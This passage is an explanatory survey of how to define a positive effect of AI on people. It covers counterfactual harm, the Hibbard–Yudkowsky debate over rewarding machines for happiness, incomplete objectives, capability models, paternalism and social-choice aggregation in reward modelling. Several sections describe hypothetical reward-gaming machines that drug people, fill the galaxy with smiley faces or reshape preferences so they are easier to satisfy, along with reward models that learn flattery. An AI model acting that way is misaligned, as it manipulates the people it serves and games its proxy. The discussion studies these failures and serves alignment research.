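Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because the trade leaves Alice exposed to the same market swings as before. It would sooner cancel her investment. An assistant that penalises harm, with the original investment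 as the default, makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower, so its caution depends on the value someone chooses for λ.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an AI can't reliably avoid harm if its objective depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a needlessly harmful policy score best. Retraining the AI after the change would not help. The theorem holds only if people's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on actions, which is almost always true. It doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

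### What the formula needs to know

Computing harm requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and chance. The algorithm uses what happened to a patient to infer the chance factors, such as an allergy, and then reruns the equations with the default action. An AI that does this relies on its own model, which may be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes how to infer, but only approximately, how much harm an AI expects its decisions to cause from the way it behaves.

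Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model of how much each daily dose reduces symptoms, based on pooled data from randomised trials. The default was no drug, so harm meant doing worse on the drug than without it. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%.

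These results come from a calculation, not from a trial of the lower doses. It also assumes that chance factors carry over from one dose to another, so that a patient who does unusually well on the drug would have done unusually well without it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that such assumptions are untestable because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

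In a trial of either A or B, 80% of treated patients would survive, compared with 50% of untreated ones. Doctors still could not tell how many of the 20 in every 100 who died after treatment would have lived without it. The number could be anywhere from none, as with A, to all 20, as with B. Testing more patients would not narrow that range unless doctors also learned something about who was likely to die, such as which patients had the allergy.

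### Verdicts that change with the baseline

Suppose an AI chooses between A and B for all 100 patients. The table counts only life and death.

| Baseline | A harms | A benefits | B harms | B benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment, with all 100 alive | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Without the AI, a doctor gives everyone A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Without the AI, a doctor gives everyone B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
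| The best treatment for each patient | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The two treatments have the same net effect, benefits minus harms, in every row. The choice of baseline cannot change which treatment does better overall, because each row compares both with the same baseline. But it changes the net effect from a gain of 30 lives to a loss of 20, and so determines whether that effect is positive.

The baseline can also change which treatment someone prefers if they count harms more heavily than benefits. They prefer A if the default is no treatment and B if the default is B. In the row where the doctor gives B, A harms the 20 patients who die of the disease under A, because B would have saved them.

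Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, which they treat as part of the question. Their examples show that the choice can determine whether they find harm. If a doctor has a duty to give a treatment but doesn't and the patient dies, they compare the doctor's inaction with the treatment and find harm. If a passing stranger does nothing and the patient dies, they compare inaction with inaction and find none. The verdicts differ because of a prior judgement about who owed the patient help.

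### Defining harm by a default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that an outcome must fall below before it can count as harm. On their definition, an action harms someone if

1. the outcome is worse for that person than the default utility, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

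They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

Their notion of cause is designed to handle preemption. To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they suppose it did not happen while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The default utility handles the golf clubs case, because Robin had no claim to the clubs and is no worse off than the default. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

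The paper applies the definition to a self-driving car that suddenly detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have done. If its only options were the fence and the crash, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, alerting him belongs among the options, and the harm was strict. The definition identifies what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about but doesn't settle it.

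A similar dispute arises over a brain-scan system that is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family compares this with what would probably have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes the policy could have produced.

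Beckers and colleagues criticise the use of a default action as the baseline for harm, because an action can never cause harm compared with itself. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them would count as having done no harm, even if the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural default here is no treatment.

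They also give a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to rescue him. A sniper then shoots the soldier dead, but if the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have killed him instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm. Holding facts fixed in this way gives the right answer about Batman but seems to give the wrong one here, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

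The rival definition also has trouble with treatment A. If the default utility is survival, A harms the 20 patients it fails to save, because B would have saved them. Beckers and colleagues could avoid this by letting the default vary, so that it is survival only for patients who would survive untreated. But then whoever sets the default has already distinguished killing from failing to save.

### Later work

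*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions with each other instead of comparing every action with a single default. When one action does better on average, the paper measures what share of people would still do worse under it than under the other, and how much they would lose.

Sawant and Stensrud found that comparing actions two at a time can rank them in a circle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, a sixth of untreated patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the others with an extremely drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But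 weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment.

The circle arises because this method changes the baseline with each comparison and counts a slight loss the same as a fatal one. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the circle if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the counterfactual comparison and rank treatments by expected utility alone. This also avoids the circle, but it makes A and B equally good again.

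Calculating expected utility also requires a value for each outcome. Sawant and Stensrud score the tuberculosis outcomes from 0 for death to 10 for a cure without side effects. If a latent infection scores 5, a less resistant infection 4 and the most resistant infection 3, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If the scores are instead 8, 5 and 1, that ranking reverses. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order and differ only in how much better one outcome is than another, which no causal model can determine.

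## What would make an effect on people positive?

Scoring an outcome requires a welfare measure, a rule for judging how well a person's life goes. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of well-being into four families. Hedonic theories equate well-being with happiness, meaning pleasure, satisfaction with life and freedom from pain. Conative theories equate it with fulfilled desires. In objective list theories, some things, such as close relationships and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories emphasise the exercise of human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach, which focuses on what people have a real opportunity to do.

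The same AI can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a lonely widower spends every evening talking to an AI companion. He is cheerful and wants the conversations to continue, so the AI does well on happiness and satisfied preferences. But he has stopped seeing his sister, which is a loss on any list that includes close relationships. Whether he has lost an opportunity depends on whether he could still see her if he chose to.

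### The proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Happiness looks like the easiest measure to give a machine, because people show it in their faces and voices. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness from facial expressions, voices and body language, then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Those machines would use reinforcement learning, coming to favour whatever behaviour brought them the most reward. They would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy. They would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices.

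Yudkowsky argued in May 2003 that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy this objective, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He said the machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard (2003) answered by email the next day that such a machine would not be intelligent. An intelligent one would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour and learn to associate happiness with family life, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, whose simple pleasure in its mother's warmth and milk grows into a rich set of feelings about her. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him too, yet it had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

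Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of value concrete enough for a machine to use. The guidelines from Yudkowsky's own institute did not define their value words, and Hibbard thought this gave a loophole to anyone who wanted to avoid building safe AI.

The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. In it, he wondered whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story, which he later said might not be true, about a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back for testing but no better than chance on the Pentagon's own. The network had learned to recognise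 the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by a picture of a smiley. He added that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea Hibbard had already replaced in 2004, when he proposed two learning processes that would run continuously. One would learn what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to bring happiness about.

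Yudkowsky (2006) answered that an AI consists of its code and does not receive it as a set of instructions that it could reject as foolish. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, a galaxy of tiny smiles far outweighs its programmers' frowns. He did not see how the two-process design would help.

In a further email, Yudkowsky wrote that being able to tell two things apart does not mean classifying them as people would. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, which even a crude program can do because the pixels differ. But if the trainers label three photographs of smiles as good examples and several photographs of dogs, cats and boats as bad ones, the labels are equally consistent with a rule that counts smileys as smiles and a rule that does not. He thought a network the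 size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if the Army had trained it on the same pictures.

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrated how many rules there are. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. A vast number of these rules fit any realistic set of examples, and the learning method determines which one the machine adopts.

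Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone would not make a machine classify things as Hibbard wanted. Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because a machine could distinguish smileys from people and still earn its reward from smileys. However, the smiley example shows only that a machine could adopt the wrong rule. How likely that is depends on the learning method and the training data, and neither man had a detailed design to argue about.

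By 2008, Hibbard had changed the machine's objective from happiness to people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that the machine would get the most reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified, and he said that a newer design of his own superseded the idea. He still considered the smiley argument mistaken, but he called it moot.

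### The right concept and the right goal

Yudkowsky's two examples from 2003 may involve different mistakes. A machine that makes mannequins has learned the wrong concept of happiness, because a mannequin feels nothing. A drugged person, however, may be truly happy. If drugging everyone would still be bad, then the machine could have the right concept of happiness, and its makers should have wanted something besides happiness.

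The smileys illustrate the same problem as the mannequins, as does an example from the 2008 essay in which a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile wires people's faces into permanent smiles. A smile is only a proxy for happiness, a measurable stand-in for what matters, so recognizing smiles more accurately would not help.

Hibbard's concession concerns the choice of goal. If a machine lowers people's standards, they may be satisfied with their lives until they die. Anyone who objects that they are not truly satisfied is using "satisfied" to mean more than a feeling, and has included other values, such as freedom from manipulation, in its meaning.

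Hibbard's 2003 reply treated both problems as failures of intelligence. But his reason for not drugging his wife was presumably that he also cared about other things, such as her freedom, and not that he expected the drug to make her less happy. His machine would value freedom only as far as it made people happy. In 2006 he suggested several refinements, including giving the dead the lowest possible happiness score so that the machine would have no incentive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed the refinements as rearranging deck chairs. The rule about the dead may well work as a patch, but Hibbard had to add it because a measure of happiness does not include a judgement about death.

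### Do listeners supply the values?

Almost everyone understands without being told that Hibbard did not mean molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky argued that people know this because they know what they want from the machine. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. What counts as a smile therefore depends on the purpose, and people decide it without noticing that they are using their own values.

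New technology creates cases that no earlier example covers. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. A machine could study every living and dead person in ancient Greece and learn nothing about whether withdrawing life support would be murder, because no ancient Greek was ever on it. People had to work out an answer by moral argument, and they reached different answers.

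If this is right, "a positive effect on humanity" sounds clear only because each listener fills in the meaning from their own values. Readers assume that it excludes drugging everyone, although the phrase does not mention drugs. An engineer who gave a machine the phrase would not be giving it those values.

The obvious reply is that modern AI models understand such phrases well. The network in Yudkowsky's tank example learned from 100 labelled photographs, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they care about and argue over hard cases, possibly including the case of the smileys. Yudkowsky thought the solution would have to go beyond learning from labelled examples, and a language model does most of its early learning by predicting unlabelled text.

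There is some evidence for this reply. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research on models' inner workings suggesting that models contain many features corresponding to ethical concepts, although researchers can steer these features only partly and unreliably. They also cite Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements, as a useful baseline. Its data came from fairly similar people, so it may have learned one group's values. Newer tests check whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and reasons consistently, and some accept a range of defensible answers because there is often no single correct one.

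The reply refutes the claim that a machine cannot learn where people draw the borders of familiar concepts. It is weaker for cases on which people have not yet formed a view. It also does not address motives, since a machine may understand what people value without acting on it, like the car-factory AI. And a model that judges ordinary cases well may fail when another machine searches for the outcome the model rates highest. If the model wrongly gives a strange outcome a near-perfect score, the search will tend to find it.

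If a model can apply the words "a positive effect on humanity" as sensibly as a thoughtful person would, a definition of friendliness may be able to use them. But the precision would come from the model, so anyone who wanted to know what the definition required would have to study the model.

### Satisfied preferences

One way to avoid choosing values for people is to give them what they want. This avoids the problem of the drug, because most people do not want a machine to drug them. It also allows for one person wanting a quiet life and another a dangerous one.

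People often want things that are bad for them by their own standards. Laukkonen and colleagues note that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. This matters for current AI because developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers usually ask raters to judge by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than simply report what they want, but if raters like flattery, a model that earns high ratings may still learn to flatter.

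A common remedy is to count only informed desires, or desires that people wish they had. Someone who wants a cigarette may also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Extrapolated volition takes this idea further. Laukkonen and colleagues do not rely on it because they doubt that everyone's reflections would lead to one coherent answer.

Hibbard's concession also applies here. A machine can satisfy preferences by changing the world or by changing the preferences, and the second may be easier. Counting only the preferences people had at the start would prevent this, but people also change their minds for good reasons. A tutor who leads a student to love mathematics changes what she wants without harming her. Even a machine that could learn preferences accurately from behaviour would need a way to tell this student from someone it had manipulated.

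### What a list leaves out

A list of goods doesn't rely on what people want, and it can include friendship and freedom as well as happiness. But somebody must write the list, and they may leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains a theorem about how much harm such an omission could do.

Their model makes these assumptions:

1. People care about L features of the world, and more of any feature is always better.
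2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the world can have more of one feature only by having less of another.
3. The machine's objective includes J of these features, where J is less than L, and increases with each feature it includes.
4. The machine keeps improving the world by this objective until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible score, or for ever if there is no highest score.

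In one example, a company's recommendation system chooses what people see online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is very hard to measure, so they put only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, because the system keeps taking attention and screen space away from diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two of the four goals the designers include.

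The theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. The main condition is that, for every level of overall value, the possible worlds that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a world that is impossible or bad. If this holds, then for any level of value u, however low, the machine will drive overall value down to u or below, provided at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that without the main condition there is no such guarantee.

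The proof is short.

1. Among all the possible worlds worth at least u, take the one that scores highest by the machine's objective.
2. From there, the machine can reduce an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. Its score goes up.
3. The starting world had the highest score of any world worth at least u, so every world with a higher score must be worth less than u.
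4. A machine that fully pursues its objective will reach those higher scores, and so it will pass below u.

A small example with the wheat planner illustrates the conditions. Suppose people value the first 10 units of wheat at 3 points each, and any further units at 1 point each. They value each unit of river health at 2 points, and negative health means pollution. River health starts at 20, and producing a unit of wheat lowers it by 1. The planner's objective includes only wheat.

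| Wheat | River health | Value of wheat | Value of river | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | −30 | 70 | −60 | 10 |
| 100 | −80 | 120 | −160 | −40 |

After the first 10 units, each further unit of wheat lowers overall value by one point, and this loss can grow without limit if pollution can. If river health could not drop below 5, however, the planner would have to stop at 15 units of wheat, leaving overall value at 45, which is better than at the start. So an incomplete objective is disastrous only if something it omits can get very bad. Anyone who tested the planner up to 10 units would have seen the objective and people's welfare rise together.

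A complete list of what makes an effect positive would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract. Contracts between people routinely leave out terms, partly because some are too costly to enforce. People often accept the gaps because they expect a third party with better information, such as a court, to fill them later. The paper suggests that AI researchers should likewise assume a perfect objective is out of reach and design for the mismatch between the AI's objective and what people want.

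Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One is to make the machine leave unchanged every feature omitted from its objective. In their model, any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect a large number of features that nobody has named. The other is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the revisions. With the wheat planner, people could add the river to the objective once wheat reached 10.

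The theorem is about a machine that pushes its objective to the limit, and real systems usually stop well short of that. NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, noted a concern in its summary of the reviews (2020) about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern does not affect the proof, but it means a developer cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular system with an incomplete objective has already passed the point where increasing the objective further makes people worse off.

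### Real opportunities

A measure of opportunities does not require everyone to want the same life. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned Sen and Nussbaum's approach into a formal model of how AI benefits a person. It starts from "functionings", the things a person can be or do, such as being healthy or reading books:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, s the conditions of their society, c their own characteristics, f how they use the resources, and b the resulting set of functionings. An older woman who wants to read library books needs a library she can reach, a society that lets her use it, and the ability to read, so giving her a book would not help her if she cannot see the print.

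The model then defines three sets of options.

- Q, her freedom, contains every b she could achieve by choosing differently among her available resources and ways of using them.
- Q*, her real freedom, contains the options in Q that keep her at or above a minimum level of each basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment.
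- M contains her best available lives. A life belongs in M if no other option in Q is at least as good for all her goals and better for one.

An AI's interaction with her is beneficial if it improves at least one of these sets. An interaction improves a set if every old option has a counterpart in the new set that is at least as good, and some new option is better than an old one. London and Heidari judge the options in Q by whatever preferences she has, those in Q* by her access to basic capabilities, and those in M by her considered values.

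If only Q improves, the benefit is weak and may be trivial. A smart speaker lets people play music without reaching for a phone. This gives them a new option, but it does little to advance most users' plans. A meaningful benefit must improve Q* or M. An AI that finds earthquake victims in collapsed buildings protects their basic capabilities. One that plans meals and shopping for a man in the early stages of cognitive decline may let him keep living on his own. London and Heidari point out that people who depend on a system for something this important are vulnerable when it fails.

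The distinction is useful because almost any product benefits somebody in the weak sense, and the smart speaker would qualify as friendly if weak benefit were enough. The model also includes two limits that no benefit can override, however large. An interaction must not leave someone who had real freedom with no option above the basic minimum, and it must not take away any of a person's best available lives without leaving something at least as good. Improving the widower's mood would not excuse an AI that cut him off from his sister if seeing her was part of every life he considered best.

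The model also does not require one scale for everything, so a person can value work and family without a rate of exchange between them. But without such a rate, many changes cannot be judged better or worse. Suppose the woman's only best life scores 6 for work and 4 for family, and an AI makes possible a life that scores 9 and 3. London and Heidari describe an improvement as something that expands a set of options, but by their formula the new life does not improve M, because it is worse for family and so does not beat the old one. Many people would call the offer a benefit, since she can turn it down.

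The model handles Hibbard's problem better than a measure of happiness does. A machine that made people easier to satisfy might leave them content while removing their chance to live the lives they had considered best. The model treats a person's values as fixed, so this would be impermissible by their original values. But London and Heidari leave changes in values to later work, and a machine that altered both people's options and their values might look harmless to anyone who applied the model afterwards.

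The model also covers only the time of the interaction, not a whole life, and somebody has to choose the minimum levels. London and Heidari want it to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary. They do not intend developers to turn it into code that checks AI systems automatically, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries. So the model is more useful for arguing about whether a system benefits someone than for giving a machine its objective.

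### Flourishing without a single reward

Laukkonen and colleagues propose combining the theories of well-being rather than choosing among them. They suggest that virtues help people reach worthwhile goals, which in turn brings satisfaction and happiness. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, proposes human flourishing as a goal of AI development alongside safety. They compare this change to the rise of positive psychology, which studies what makes lives go well, in a field that had concentrated on mental illness.

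On one view, preventing harm is only a minimum and doesn't describe what a positive effect would be. An AI could obey every safety rule and still leave its users more dependent or less able to think for themselves. Similarly, a doctor is supposed to promote health as well as avoid injuring patients. The original definition of friendly AI also required both benefit and the absence of harm.

But they do not want developers to turn flourishing into a single reward, as Hibbard did with happiness. Cultures and individuals disagree about what flourishing includes, and its parts can conflict. What helps a child may not help an adult, and a good life can include struggle and even suffering. Flourishing also depends on families and institutions, so a rating of one conversation misses much of it. They describe any attempt to write flourishing into a fixed reward as incomplete contracting.

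Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could train separate measures of traits such as honesty and helpfulness, or let communities add their own small models to a general one. Researchers could also follow users over long periods to see whether an AI helps them grow or makes them dependent. Existing tests, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly score answers to single questions. For quicker feedback than long studies provide, Laukkonen and colleagues would measure changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or check whether someone who finished a task with an AI's help can later do it alone.

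That last measure would catch some failures that measures of happiness and preferences miss. A student who gets finished essays from an AI may be delighted and ask for more, but she will not have learned to write one. The measure is still a proxy, and not always a good one, since few people who use a translation program want to learn the language.

Keeping the measures separate also does not remove the need to choose between them. If a comforting answer would be less honest, the AI must still give one answer, and something in its training or instructions determines which. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that in current methods, a model that judges other models' answers may resolve such conflicts in ways nobody can see. Separate measures at least make the conflict visible to the people who build the system. But the theorem on omitted features still applies if all the measures leave out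 the same thing and the system pursues them hard enough.

### The objection from paternalism

A machine that promotes people's flourishing might, for their own good, override their wishes. It could have a hidden idea of the good life, push users towards it and call this kindness. Laukkonen and colleagues take this objection seriously and ask when, if ever, an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of the user's long-term good, and who is entitled to say what that good is.

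Laukkonen and colleagues think users should decide what the system aims at. Someone who wants to write a novel might authorise an AI to discourage him from watching videos all morning. The AI would then resist what he wants now to serve a goal he chose. They contrast this with a company setting the goal for him. They also think anyone who wants an AI that just follows instructions should be able to have one. They want many institutions to offer different sets of values for AI systems, because they think any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

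London and Heidari give a stricter test for cases in which nobody has authorised anything. A man who wants the uptown train is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the downtown one, and his friend drags him off. The friend is justified because

1. she knows what he would choose if he were thinking clearly,
2. he is unaware of a fact that would change his choice,
3. there is no time to tell him, and
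4. pulling him off costs him less than the mistake would.

She would not be justified in injuring him or stopping the whole train. London and Heidari think such cases are rare, and they should be even rarer for a chatbot, which can nearly always tell the user what it knows and let him choose.

The consent answer works well for the novelist, but it changes what counts as success. If a well-informed adult chooses an AI that flatters him, Laukkonen and colleagues would let him have it, even though they regard flattery as a failure of current systems. The developer then succeeds by giving him a real choice, and whether he flourishes is partly up to him. This standard is closer to a measure of opportunities than to the four theories they set out to combine.

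Consent is also harder to obtain from people who do not make the choice. In one of their examples, a parent buys a homeschooling package that determines the values of a child's AI tutor. The parent has consented, but the child will grow up with the results. A system of free choice also favors some ways of life over others. Laukkonen and colleagues would build AI around values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. They acknowledge that some cultures reject those values and that many people will find any such choice of values harmful.

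## Whose good counts, and how are gains and losses combined?

Almost anything a powerful AI does will help some people and hurt others, so to judge whether it is good for humanity, someone must decide whose gains and losses count and how to combine them. This would be true even if we could perfectly measure how well each person's life goes.

Organisations that publish principles for AI seldom make these decisions. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines*, examined 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Forty-one mentioned promoting good, but few defined it. Companies tended to emphasise benefits to their customers, while other documents named society, "as many people as possible", humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". These groups' interests can conflict, since a system that makes factory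 farming cheaper might benefit customers but greatly harm animals.

Avoiding harm was a more common aim than doing good, appearing in 60 of the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed. No African or South American country had issued guidelines of its own. A newer paper, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), compares several such reviews. One of them, covering 93 documents, lists beneficence among eight shared principles, whereas Jobin and colleagues found it in fewer than half of theirs. Wider agreement that AI should do good doesn't settle who should benefit.

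### Ten people and four rules

Suppose an AI reorganises a village's water supply. Ten villagers start out equally well off. Nine gain 3 units of welfare each and one loses 20, compared with a baseline in which nobody's welfare changes. An aggregation rule combines these ten changes into one verdict.

| Rule | An effect is positive if | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | gains add up to more than losses | 27 − 20 = +7 | positive |
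| Majority | more people gain than lose | 9 against 1 | positive |
| Pareto | someone gains and nobody loses | one person loses | not positive |
| Worst-off | the worst-off person does better than the worst-off person in the baseline | −20 against 0 | not positive |

The majority rule ignores the size of the loss, so it would approve even if the tenth villager lost 2,000. The total rule would switch from approval to rejection if the loss exceeded 27, but it requires measuring different people's welfare on a common scale. The Pareto rule needs no such scale, but a loss to one person is enough for it to reject almost anything. It would reject a vaccination programme if one person died from a side effect.

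If the gains and losses were money, each of the nine villagers could pay the tenth 2.3, which would leave all ten 0.7 better off and satisfy every rule in the table. But if the tenth villager loses his life, nobody can compensate him.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a compromise called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's welfare levels instead of adding them. In their example, one option gives everybody 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The total rule ranks these equally, but multiplication favours the equal option, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. In the village, the verdict depends on people's starting welfare. The product would fall by about 45% if everyone started at 25, but rise by about 4% if everyone started at 100. It seems reasonable that a loss of 20 matters more to someone who has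 25, but the rule works only if somebody can say what counts as zero welfare.

### Arrow's theorem

People can often say which outcome they prefer even when nobody can measure how much they would gain. It would be convenient if a voting method could turn their rankings into one ranking for society. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method does this in a fully satisfactory way. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give his conditions, which in plain words are:

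1. The method works whatever rankings people have.
2. It ranks every pair of options and never goes in a circle, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, society's ranking puts A above B.
4. Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third option.

With three or more options, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

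Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose 23 people rank three plans that an AI could carry out.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If 12 of 23 people prefer plan A to plan B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a circle. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, chooses C, with 25 points to B's 24. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and so chooses B. Whichever plan the AI carried out, its makers could cite a respected voting method in support.

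Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't cover the total rule, which also uses the sizes of gains and losses. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that the theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it comes from treating people's preferences as incomparable and from needing to give people no reason to misreport them. Only the first condition is part of Arrow's theorem, and the second belongs to a separate result about insincere voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved later. But Eckersley's main point is right, since an AI that could compare how much outcomes matter to different people would have more than rankings to work with.

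### Voting theory in AI training

Developers usually collect comparisons rather than measurements of welfare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly treat disagreement among raters as noise around a shared standard, but Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard training method behaves like a voting rule. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score each answer separately, the method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does.

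With only two options, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. If the ten villagers each chose between the old water supply and the new one, nine would choose the new one. These choices would be the same whether the tenth villager stood to lose 20 or 2,000.

Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't set each score separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank an answer below another that every rater likes less. One remedy they describe is to ask each person for two comparisons instead of one. Under some assumptions about how people choose, this reveals enough about the population to apply whatever welfare rule the developer wants. Another remedy applies when majorities go in a circle. An AI could then choose at random, with odds set so that no other choice or mixture of choices would beat it on average.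 For the 23 voters, this means choosing A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, because many of the mistakes they could make are well known. One is treating near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Chatbots produce many nearly identical answers, so a similar distortion could easily affect their training.

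Another mistake is to reward exaggeration. If three raters honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

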